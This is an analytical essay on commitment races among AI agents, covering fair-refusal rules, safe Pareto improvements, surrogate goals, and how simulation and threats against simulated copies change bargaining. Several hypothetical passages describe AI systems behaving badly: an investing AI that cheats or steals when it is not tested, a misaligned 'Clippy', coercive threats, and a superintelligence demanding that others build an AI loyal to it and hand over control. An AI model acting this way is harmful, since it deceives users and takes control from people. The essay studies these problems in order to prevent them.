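The rule deters an opponent only if the opponent predicts it and adjusts its demand. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that it is too strong to assume the opponent will do so. An agent that follows the rule won't let its opponent's commitment determine its own policy, because that would make it exploitable. The opponent can refuse to adapt for the same reason. It may have fixed its claim at $8 without considering the agent's policy, because it believed that most agents give in to unconditional demands.

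In the discussion that followed, a critic suggested that an agent might hold back because it knows others will refuse a large demand. DiGiovanni answered that this reasoning "can just be turned on its head", because a hard bargainer can equally expect fair agents to notice its commitment and claim only what is left.

In the earlier model of followers and committed agents, suppose an agent must choose its claim before it knows whether it will meet a follower or an agent that refuses by Yudkowsky's rule. Claiming $8 earns $8 from a follower and, on average, just under $5 from a refuser, while claiming $5 earns $5 from either. The larger claim is therefore better unless almost everyone is a refuser. The rule makes it unprofitable to demand too much from refusers, but the agent still profits from followers. To deter the $8 claim, refusers would have to accept it less often than the rule prescribes.

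| Chance that a refuser accepts $2 | Claimant gets from a refuser | Refuser gets | Share of refusers needed to deter a claim of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 62.5% | Just under $5 | $1.25 | Nearly all |
| 60% | $4.80 | $1.20 | 94% |
| 50% | $4 | $1 | 75% |
| 25% | $2 | $0.50 | 50% |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | 37.5% |

An opponent that can predict each agent individually will demand $8 from followers and $5 from refusers. The rule then protects everyone who uses it, without their losing anything. But an opponent that knows only what sorts of agents exist will make the same demand of them all. Distant agents seem more likely to have only this general knowledge.

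None of this would matter if every capable agent adopted the rule, but DiGiovanni gave several reasons to doubt that they will. Agents may have to commit before they are very capable. Two agents with the same decision theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. Agents may also learn different ways of bargaining, because what works best depends on whom they have bargained with.

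Yudkowsky had supported his view by analogy with the prisoner's dilemma. He devised timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents with common knowledge of each other would have to betray each other in that game, and he recommended the same suspicion about commitment races. The analogy is weak because both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and need only a way to reach it. In bargaining, as DiGiovanni stressed, there are many efficient outcomes and each side prefers a different one. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed.

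### When both agents are fair

The rule also requires each agent to know what is fair. In the earlier $10 example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave A $6.67 and B $3.33, while the Nash solution gave them $5 each. If A considers the first split fair and B the second, and neither accepts less, both get nothing.

Now suppose that each predicts the other's standard and follows the rule. A thinks B deserves $3.33 but expects B to claim $5, so A settles for the remaining $5 with probability two thirds (3.33 divided by 5) and otherwise claims $6.67. B thinks A deserves $5 but expects A to claim $6.67, so B settles for the remaining $3.33 with probability three quarters (5 divided by 6.67) and otherwise claims $5. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

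| | B settles for $3.33 | B claims $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A settles for $5** | $5, $3.33 (half of the time) | $5, $5 (one time in six) |
| **A claims $6.67** | $6.67, $3.33 (one time in four) | $0, $0 (one time in twelve) |

On average, A gets $5 and B gets $3.33, so each gets what the *other* considers fair for it. Together they lose $1.67, which is the overlap between their standards. Half of the loss comes from clashes and half from cases where both give way and leave money unclaimed. They do much better than they would with two rigid claims, and neither could raise its average by pretending to have a more demanding standard.

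Yudkowsky had suggested another way to handle such disagreements in an earlier post. Each agent draws up a list of deals that starts with the one it considers fair. Every later deal is worse for the agent and slightly worse for the other side, so the other side gains nothing by pushing the agent further down the list. The agents settle where their lists meet, which wastes some of the value they could have shared but avoids a fight.

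DiGiovanni imagined a misaligned AI called Clippy that declines to take part. Clippy is confident that its opponent, an AI called Friendly, will back down in an ordinary confrontation. It also fears that Friendly would demand more if both knew the worst outcome had been ruled out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

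### Can a rival punish an agent's idea of fairness?

In the example with two standards, A can't gain by exaggerating its own standard, but it would gain by changing B's. Soto argued that an opponent can use the logic of refusal to do this. The opponent can look at an agent's notion of fairness and punish the agent according to how far that notion is from the opponent's own.

Suppose B stops settling and always claims $5 as long as A believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A still settles two thirds of the time, so B's average remains $3.33. But A's average falls from $5 to $3.33, because it now gets nothing whenever it claims $6.67. A would get $5 if it adopted the Nash solution instead, so B has given A a reason to switch at almost no cost to itself. A can do the same to B by always claiming $6.67, which keeps A's average at $5 and cuts B's from $3.33 to $2.50. If both try it, they are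 back to two rigid claims and get nothing.

Soto saw no general way to decide which agent should adapt. If A thinks that B will respond to A's policy, A should try to shape B's choice. If A thinks that B is already trying to shape A's choice, A may do better by giving way. He described this as a guess about whether B is one level less sophisticated than A or one level more.

Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play a game in which whoever picks the higher level gets $9. He expects sufficiently smart agents not to try to be more sophisticated than their opponents, and to bargain in a way that gives their opponents no reason to try either. If an opponent insisted on playing this game, he would turn down any offer below $9, whatever level the opponent chose.

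Soto accepted that a superintelligence could act this way and that most of them might, but he asked why this was likely. He argued that the wish not to reward one-upmanship is itself a notion of fairness, about how to bargain rather than how to divide the money, and that agents with different early beliefs may not share it. He added that the agent that refuses a bad offer loses money too. Soto said he would be much more hopeful about coordination if he were convinced that trapped priors were not a problem.

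Yudkowsky's answer explains how an agent can resist pressure to accept less than it considers fair, but not why two such agents should have compatible standards of fairness. In the example, A and B could both follow his advice perfectly and still lose a sixth of the money, and they would lose all of it if each also treated the other's standard as an attempt at exploitation. Something like this may happen among people. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post knew of groups whose members had ended up punishing one another because they were coordinating on slightly different principles, even though they were trying to be careful about this kind of problem.

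### Kokotajlo's reasons for optimism

Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about what rational agents would do, since his own argument concerned only narrow consequentialists. He was less sure that people would build any other kind of AI. An expert asked today for a theory of rational choice would probably offer CDT, EDT or the best responses of standard game theory, all of which are narrow in his sense. An AI might absorb such ideas early, or learn them because they work well when no other agents are involved. It might already be in the race by the time it could change itself.

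But he also thought that agents tend to leave this state. A narrow consequentialist that understands commitment races can see that others will bully it, so it has a reason to become something else. The more agents there are with the evolved and cultural defences mentioned earlier, the less worthwhile bullying becomes, because bullies waste resources on fights and may provoke everyone else into joining forces. Kokotajlo also drew evidence from history. Some cultures have let people bind themselves by oath, and many have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests get along without rewarding exploiters.

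He gave kidnapping as an example of how a society can cope even if individuals give in to threats. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a loved one, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai replied that exploitation by a superintelligence could be far worse than people are used to. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive, reasonably content and under watch. A superintelligence could instead demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control.

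These reasons for hope are weaker when the agents have no contact. No government can police two regions that will never exchange a signal, and a coalition can punish a distant bully only by refusing to deal with it. An agent can also stop being a narrow consequentialist without becoming fair, like Parfit's threat-fulfiller, who carries out her threats whatever the consequences.

### The dispute in 2026

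The argument continued after DiGiovanni published the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. The agenda describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. DiGiovanni prefers to change how the agents bargain in a way that leaves everyone at least as well off, partly because this doesn't require them to agree on what is fair.

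A commenter cited Samin's post and expected smart agents to solve the problem without any such remedy if they followed a logical decision theory (a family that includes timeless and updateless decision theory). DiGiovanni replied that the post shows only why threatening an agent known to follow the rule would be unwise. The threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected the agent to follow some other policy.

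A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk argued under Samin's post that the threatener and the target face the same choice between a strategy that depends on what the other does and one that does not. Any reason for the target to choose an unconditional strategy also applies to the threatener. The symmetry may break in the target's favour, for example if the many agents that might be threatened cooperate, but other differences could favour the threatener.

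*Taboo “equilibrium”*, by DiGiovanni, describes three ways in which two agents, Alice and Bob, might make their demands compatible, and how each could fail. Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice may have written hers to demand more from anyone who looks. He could choose a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but Alice's program could demand more from programs of that kind. Or the two could reason so similarly that a fair demand from one is strong evidence of a fair demand from the other, but rational agents may fall into several clusters and reason alike only within their own. DiGiovanni claims that advanced agents able to make any conditional commitment they like could still fail to coordinate, but does not conclude that clashes are inevitable, or even that risking them is rational.

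### What is harder without contact?

Distance solves one problem with the rule, which is that a refusal has to be final. If an agent that refuses a bad offer will consider a better one afterwards, an opponent can start by demanding $9. A reader of Samin's post calculated that the opponent gets $9 about half the time and an equal split otherwise, for an average of about $7. Final refusals are awkward among people, who often have good reasons to come back with a new offer, but distant agents never get a second round.

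But a distant agent that simulates the refuser in detail may predict both the odds and the result of the dice roll. It could then demand $6 whenever the refuser was going to accept and $5 otherwise, which would earn it about $5.83 on average. To prevent this, the refuser needs a source of randomness that the simulation can't reproduce.

Fairness is the larger difficulty, because the following ways of handling disagreements about it all require the parties to interact. Yudkowsky's fictional children refuse fewer offers over many rounds as they learn what the others consider fair. People who disagree can also explain themselves or compensate someone they have treated badly. One participant in the debate proposed that agents commit in advance only to a procedure, in which they would first agree on a description of their situation and then apply a standard solution to it.

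Agents without contact have to infer each other's standards by reasoning alone. The method that cut the loss to one sixth in the example worked only because A knew that B believed in the Nash solution and B knew A's standard. If each had assumed that the other shared its own standard, they would have claimed $6.67 and $5 and got nothing. Agents that trade gardens for libraries have no common unit for defining an equal split, and they may disagree about what each would have had without a deal.

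The rule also becomes much more wasteful as the agents' ideas of fairness move further apart. A refuser that thinks half the money is fair still accepts more than half of demands for $9, but one that thinks the other agent deserves only $1 accepts just 11 percent of them. A reader of Samin's post worried that in bargains more complicated than dividing money, the rule could be almost as destructive as never giving in, unless agents revise their ideas of fairness when they are refused. Samin answered that agents dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise them, and certainly not towards anything asymmetric.

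## What limits the damage if incompatible commitments are made?

Agents that refuse unfair demands can still clash if their ideas of fairness differ, so it matters how much a clash destroys. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a rule for shrinking overlapping claims to limit the loss, but each agent must know what the other has taken before it can destroy part of what the other has taken. Most other proposals also assume that the agents can exchange messages or inspect each other.

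### Leaving the terms until later

An agent could commit early to a procedure for reaching terms and leave the terms open. One proposal is that agents first agree on a description of their situation and then apply a standard bargaining solution. They would use whatever they know by the time they meet, so an agent that commits to the procedure early doesn't have to keep acting on its early beliefs.

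Kokotajlo wanted the commitment to be flexible enough to handle agents that used somewhat different procedures. He also asked what would happen with reasonable, cooperative agents that didn't want to agree on a description. Several commitments that once seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe. The proposer agreed that the details were unclear and suggested that an agent might follow the procedure unless a trusted "deliberation module" found a good reason not to. Like open-minded updatelessness, this lets the agent correct an early mistake, but an opponent may be able to exploit whatever arguments would change the module's decision.

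Distant agents would each have to predict which description the other would use. If A thinks B would do badly without a deal, but B expects to do well, they will calculate different terms. An agent can still postpone choosing its terms until it knows more, but that doesn't make its terms match anyone else's.

A simpler conditional commitment is to claim 60 percent and withdraw the claim if it clashes with the other agent's. But others could exploit this or any other program that lowers its demand after a clash, so the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks an agent may stick to an unconditional claim. This problem is the same whether or not the agents can communicate.

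### The Boomerang protocol

The Boomerang protocol gives agents time to notice a clash before their commitments bind. Each agent publishes its commitment on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain. The commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, perhaps a minute. Before that period ends, the agent submits an encrypted decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, which it reveals afterwards. Only the agent that published second may make its decision depend on the other's.

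Suppose that in Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, while a driver who goes straight alone gains 10 and one who swerves loses 20. Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, both can see that Alice committed first, and Bob can decide to withdraw if she doesn't. A further rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob. He might propose that they both stop, he declares her the tougher driver, and he pays her 1. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

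The encryption keeps agents from starting a new race to show that their decisions are final. Anyone who learns an agent's decision before the deadline can cancel that agent's commitment, so Alice can't gain by telling Bob early that she will go straight. Bob could still go straight, hoping that Alice will be too frightened to do the same. Agents could also commit outside the system, unless committing within it is easier or more credible. The protocol's designer thought the hardest part would be getting a suitable system to adopt the rules.

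None of this works between distant agents without contact, because they have no shared record and nobody to cancel their commitments. If neither has predicted the other, neither is first, so they can't use the order of commitment to decide who gives way.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. It is meant for cases where agents can't agree on a compromise because they disagree about what would happen without one. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who goes straight. The drivers don't have to settle that disagreement to use an SPI.

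The usual approach is to replace the clash with something less destructive while bargaining as if the replacement were just as bad. For example, two AIs could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

Take the two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100 units and a war would destroy 60 of them, with each side equally likely to win the remaining 40. Each AI gets 20 units on average if they fight, but an AI that gives way gets 40.

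DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied agents that act through programs able to read each other's code. They proposed "renegotiation programs", each of which contains a default program and a proposal for replacing wasteful outcomes. If A's default is to demand 60 percent, its renegotiation program works as follows:

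1. Check whether B's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default and demand 60 percent.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other. Here, both demand 60 percent and go to war.
3. Compare the replacements that the two programs propose for this outcome. Suppose both propose a lottery for the undamaged resource, with the same odds as the war.
4. If the proposals match, accept the result of the lottery. If they don't, go to war.

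With matching proposals, each AI gets 50 units on average instead of 20. If B's default had been to accept 40, there would have been nothing to renegotiate and A would still have got 60.

But the lottery also makes clashing more attractive. An AI that expects a real war would rather accept 40 than get 20, but if it expects the lottery, it would rather refuse and get 50. If B's default takes the lottery into account, B will stop giving way. A may then do better by refusing to take part in the lottery.

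The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage others to demand more. It has proposed two provisional conditions for this. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other had not taken part. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. An agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60 percent whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded 50 percent had it known in advance that the other would not. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

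Another solution is to offer a less attractive fallback. If A offers B no more than the 40 units B would get by giving way, B gains nothing by refusing. If B makes A the same offer, they can each take 40. This leaves 20 units unused, but each AI gets twice as much as it would from war.

### What DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved

A and B might both want to avoid war but insist on different replacements, such as lotteries with different odds. Their renegotiation demands would then be incompatible too. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A rule shared by both programs then picks an outcome that is in both sets.

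Under certain assumptions, each player provably does at least as well, in its own judgment, by using a program that guarantees it a minimum payoff as it would otherwise. This minimum is the player's payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse.

In one example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three slots for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each assistant thinks the other probably runs a program that insists on its own favourite slot but gives way to anyone who insists unconditionally. So both insist unconditionally and there is no meeting, even though their programs could have responded to each other's code. Under the theorem, each assistant gets at least 1. They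 may do no better, because in games with conflicting interests there are always some beliefs that would keep the players at the minimum.

The guarantee helps most when a clash is worse than surrender. In the 60 percent example, if one AI could end up with the whole resource, the worst efficient outcome for the other is zero. A guarantee of at least zero doesn't help an AI that expects 20 units from war, but it would be very valuable if war could leave that AI with a loss of 1,000 units.

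The theorem assumes that the players submit their programs independently and that the programs can read each other exactly. It also assumes the players are certain that nobody will punish them for offering to renegotiate. One argument for this last assumption is that A can withhold its fallback from anyone who bargains harder against agents that offer one, which removes the reason to bargain harder.

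The Center on Long-Term Risk lists two objections. First, an agent that fears exploitation might avoid looking at the details of another's program and base its demands on a rough sign, such as whether the other uses SPIs at all. Second, the published algorithm makes its fallback offer to any program of the right type, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The center thinks a conditional offer would fix the second problem but hasn't confirmed this. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument may also hold when agents don't commit simultaneously.

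### Surrogate goals

An agent can also try to redirect threats towards something it doesn't care about by giving its successor an extra goal, which *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes as a "honeypot". Oesterheld proposed redirecting threats in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

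Suppose A cares about gardens and builds a successor that cares about them too but also hates glass spheres. B demands 30 units from the successor. B can threaten either to destroy gardens worth 100 units to A or to make glass spheres. B would lose 10 units by destroying the gardens and 9 by making the spheres. The successor gives in to either threat half of the time.

| | B gains on average | A loses on average |
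|---|---|---|
| **B threatens the gardens** | 10 | 65 |
| **B threatens to make spheres** | 10.5 | 15 |

B prefers to threaten with spheres because these threats succeed just as often and B loses less when the successor refuses. A still hands over as much as before, but its gardens are no longer at risk.

This works only if the costs and the successor's responses are right. Baumann noted in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is compared with the other. If making spheres costs B 12 units instead of 9, B will keep threatening the gardens.

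A surrogate goal can also attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that a surrogate goal worsens the target's bargaining position if the threatener loses less by carrying out threats against that goal. Suppose the successor gives in only 10 percent of the time. B would then lose 6 units on average by threatening the gardens, so B leaves A alone. But if B lost only 1 unit by making spheres, it would gain 2.1 units on average by threatening to make them. To prevent this, the successor would have to give in even less often to such threats.

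### Oesterheld's "justification gap"

An SPI may be better than an agent's default without being the agent's best option. The Center on Long-Term Risk attributes this objection to Oesterheld, who called it a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. The surrogate goal improves on a default in which A's successor has A's original goals and faces the original threats. But this doesn't show that a surrogate goal is better than A's other options, such as binding the successor to refuse all threats.

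One possible answer is for A to adopt the surrogate goal first and decide on other commitments later. Whoever sets the successor's demands will then care about the spheres and have a reason not to provoke threats. If A set the demands first, it could be reckless, knowing that the damage would later fall on the surrogate goal. Oesterheld warned of the same danger for a person who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years and lets that change their decisions in the meantime.

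DiGiovanni and colleagues instead tried to find an SPI that improves on every possible original strategy. This removes the special role of the default, but they still need assumptions about the players' beliefs to show that each player would choose to take part.

### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Renegotiation programs rely on each agent knowing how the other makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check just by watching what happens.

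In their main example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is always worse for a country, so each only has to choose how to claim the disputed part, which is a game of Chicken. If each country expects to win 5 units, no fixed deal can satisfy both, because the highest total available is 7.

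Instead, they agree to play a "token game". Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They then carry out the actions they agreed on beforehand for that combination.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs through the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both write "announcement"** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **One writes "navy", the other "announcement"** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
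| **Both write "navy"** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The gains come from a combination of actions that the countries would never choose separately. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, for a total of 7 rather than 5. When only one country has written "navy", a lottery gives that country the better role two thirds of the time, so it averages 5 and the other averages 2.

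Each payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.6*v* + 2. This shrinks the differences between outcomes but leaves the strategic choice the same, so the countries should write down whatever they would have done anyway. The paper lists a payoff of −5.5 for the case where both write "navy", but its formula gives −4, which a fair coin toss between joint control and war would yield on average.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found efficient ways to search for token games that use lotteries. It is much harder to find SPIs in which the parties only promise not to take certain actions. In a third approach, all parties credibly reveal what they would have done and agree on something better. An SPI of this kind exists whenever a wasteful outcome is still possible after the players rule out plainly inferior actions.

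Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, allowed players to destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result of the token game. With such contracts, SPIs exist in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. In randomly generated games, payments between players made SPIs considerably more common and more valuable. Destroying winnings can also help, because improving one player's result sometimes improves the other's so much that the strategic choice would change.

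All of these methods need a binding agreement before play starts. Distant agents can't make one, reveal pieces of paper to each other, or check afterwards whether the other kept its promise. They could compensate each other in a sense, as A does when it uses part of its region for B's libraries, but each would have to predict that the other would do so.

### How early commitments could rule out SPIs

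Agents that commit hastily can make incompatible commitments and also lose the means of limiting the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. An early AI might make a crude commitment that rules out renegotiation, or give others a reason not to take part.

Developers could do the same by accident if they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone.

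Waiting can also be a mistake. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, and agents may find it harder to agree on an SPI once one of them has moved first. An agent therefore has some reason to commit to an SPI early, although it may not yet understand SPIs well enough to choose one.

Work on these questions is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a February workshop, the April agenda and initial tests of whether AI models make commitments that rule out SPIs, but says very limited staff capacity is holding back progress.

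### When agents can only predict each other

Whether SPIs can work between agents that never meet is an open question. DiGiovanni and colleagues left for future work the cases in which programs can't read each other exactly. But the example of gardens and libraries gives some idea of what accurate prediction could achieve without an exact reading.

As before, A and B get only 1 unit each if each insists on giving only half of its region in return for all of the other's. Suppose each also has a fallback policy of giving a quarter of its region if their terms clash and it predicts that the other will give a quarter too. If both predictions are right, each gets 1.5. Either would also have got 1.5 by accepting the other's terms, so the fallback gives neither an incentive to refuse.

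If A gives a quarter and B gives nothing, A gets only 0.75. Assuming B would give nothing if A kept everything, A gains on average from the fallback if its prediction is right more than a third of the time. So this kind of renegotiation doesn't require perfect prediction.

It does require A to predict both B's final action and whether B would have asked for less if there had been no fallback. An agent that can read B's code may be able to check this, but one that reasons only about which agents are likely to exist has to guess. The two agents must also settle on the same fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agents have no conflict of interest over the rule for choosing from the outcomes both accept, just as they might be equally happy with either of two programming languages. But they still have to choose the same rule, which may be hard if they can't communicate.

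The theorem's minimum payoff wouldn't help with a failed trade like this. A's worst efficient outcome is to give its whole region to libraries and get nothing back, which is worse than the 1 unit it gets without a deal. The minimum payoff could help if B had bound itself to fill its region with things that A detests.

Surrogate goals seem better suited to agents that never meet, because A can adopt one alone and B needs no promise from A. B only has to predict the goal and how often A gives in, and it will then be in B's interest to threaten the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying whether surrogate goals could avoid the need to verify exactly what an agent would otherwise have done, but its proposal requires others to verify the change of goal instead, which a distant agent can't do. If that agent has only a general idea of what agents like A care about, it would have no reason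 to guess that A's surrogate goal involved glass spheres, so A would need one that strangers could guess.

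## What changes if one agent may be a simulation run by the other?

By running a copy of A, B can learn A's commitments much more exactly than it could from general knowledge about agents. This may also affect A, because if the copy can't tell that it is a copy, A can't be sure that it is the original. A then has self-locating uncertainty, meaning it doesn't know which of several similar observers it is.

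Even an agent that follows CDT then has a reason to care about distant predictors, since its choice may cause B's prediction.

### Paying to look inside a rival

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from the company Bobble invest it. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it cheats, Bobble takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice expects it to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank.

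Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first. In one equilibrium, she still walks away without running the simulation. In another, Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time, while Alice runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble cheats less, because a cheap check is worth making even when cheating is rare. Alice doesn't run the simulation more often.

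Simulation helps both players here because their only problem is trust. In bargaining, it can hurt the player who simulates. Kovařík and his co-authors proved that if someone pays the simulator to simulate, it always does so, and the simulated player in effect commits first. In the following game, the simulator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Simulated player goes left | Simulated player goes right |
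|---|---|---|
| **Simulator goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the simulator can't look, the simulated player goes left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator goes down and gets 2. But if the simulated player knows that the simulator will look, it goes right. The simulator's best reply is then to go up, so the simulated player gets 2 instead of 1, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2. In Chicken, subsidised simulation similarly removes the equilibrium in which the simulated driver swerves.

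These results assume that the simulator is a follower, always making its best reply to what it sees. The paper acknowledges that this assumption limits how widely the results apply. An agent with a fair-refusal policy could see a rival's claim and still refuse it.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that learns only the odds of each action, because it can't reproduce the other player's random choices. In one example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If Bob's robot is honest, each of them earns $20,000, and if it cheats, Bob keeps the loan. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how often the robot cheats. If Bob expects her to pay, he can let it cheat almost one time in six, since she would still just about break even by lending. But her expected gain from the loan would then be too small to cover the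 $2,000, so she doesn't pay and the deal collapses.

The check becomes useful again if Alice has a safer option that earns each of them $10,000 and puts only $25,000 at risk. Bob then has a reason to keep the robot honest about 88 percent of the time, because otherwise Alice would switch to the safer option. The paper also proves that deciding whether such a check would help both players is computationally hard in general.

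An agent can decide whether to refuse an unfair demand by making a random choice that the other agent can't see. But if it can also use hidden random choices to break its promises some of the time, a distant partner has less reason to trade with it.

### Making an agent doubt that it is the original

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives a simple example of how doubt about being in a simulation can change an agent's behaviour. An AI that manages a user's money gets 1 unit by investing it and 3 by stealing it. The user first runs the AI once in simulation and never gives it the money if it steals there. The AI can't tell the simulation from reality. If it steals with probability *s*, it earns (1 − *s*)(1 + 2*s*) on average, which reaches its maximum of 9/8 when *s* is one quarter.

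If the user runs two tests instead, the average becomes (1 − *s*)²(1 + 2*s*), and the AI does best by never stealing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which models agents that may face many tests before deployment, calls this a "disciplining" effect. The AI behaves well because what it does in a test determines what it can do in reality, even though nobody harms the copies in this example.

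*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a setup in which the same kind of doubt makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, both agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the game. The simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance at each level that no further simulation runs. If there were only one simulation, agents that had watched it would know they were real and would betray each other.

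If that chance is 1 percent, an agent about to choose has a 1 percent chance of being real. Suppose each agent gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal, and 5 for betraying a cooperator. Suppose too that both agents betray each other once they see a betrayal at a deeper level. An agent that betrays first then gets 5 points if it is real and 1 if it is simulated, an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating.

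This game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one in which the deepest simulation is the first round. It therefore allows the same wide range of outcomes, including unfair ones. For example, one agent could insist on being allowed to betray the other whenever the number of deeper levels is a multiple of ten. Kokotajlo's worry about repeated games also applies here, because an agent can gain by setting the other's expectations first.

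Kovařík and colleagues expect agents to use such a machine only if all of them benefit, because each would have to agree to take part. Distant agents have no shared machine, and B doesn't need A's consent to run copies of A.

### Threatening the copies

B can also use copies to threaten A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B wants A to give up part of its region, and that A would lose 50 units by doing so. B runs *k* copies of A and threatens to make each copy lose 20 units if it refuses. A cares about each copy as much as itself, and they all reason alike, so either all comply or all refuse. If they comply, the total loss is 50 units, because only the original has a region to give up. If they refuse and B carries out the threat, the total loss is 20*k* units.

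Let *r* be the chance that B threatens an agent it knows will refuse and then carries out the threat. Assume that B always threatens agents it knows will comply. Complying is then better only if 20*kr* > 50, or *r* > 2.5/*k*.

| | 9 copies | 99 copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of complying** | 50 | 50 |
| **Cost of refusing if *r* is 1** | 180 | 1,980 |
| **Cost of refusing if *r* is 0.01** | 1.8 | 19.8 |
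| **Complying is better if *r* is above** | 0.28 | 0.025 |

An agent that cares only about itself reaches the same answer if it thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, though how to assign these probabilities is disputed. With nine copies and *r* = 1, it loses 18 units on average if it refuses and 5 if it complies. An agent that follows CDT would accept this calculation too, since a copy that refuses causes its own punishment.

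The value of *r* depends on when A reasons about the threat. If A first considers the matter after working out that B is running copies and will punish any that refuse, it treats the threat as a fact and sets *r* near 1, so it gives in even if there are only three copies. An agent choosing a policy beforehand instead estimates how often agents that refuse would face such threats. If most agents like B make threats only when they expect to gain, *r* may be as low as 1 percent, and refusing is the better policy even with 99 copies.

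This gap gives A a reason to commit early, binding itself to refuse before it learns anything that would make it treat the threat as a fact. But B has a similar reason to commit early. If B binds itself to punish all refusers before it learns A's policy, A's refusal can no longer deter B. The policy then benefits A only if agents like this B are rare. With 99 copies, they are too common if A has more than a one in 40 chance of facing one.

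In the demand game, by contrast, A did better to insist on $5 unless more than 60 percent of its opponents would claim $8 regardless. Running more copies makes refusing worse for A without making complying any worse, so even a small chance of meeting an unconditional threatener can make A give in.

### Would the threat work?

If the agents have no contact, B can't tell A about the threat. It can't tell the copies either, because copies that received a message would know they were copies, and A, having received none, would know it wasn't one. The copies must therefore be in surroundings just like A's and learn of the demand as A does, by working out that something like B probably exists and would make it.

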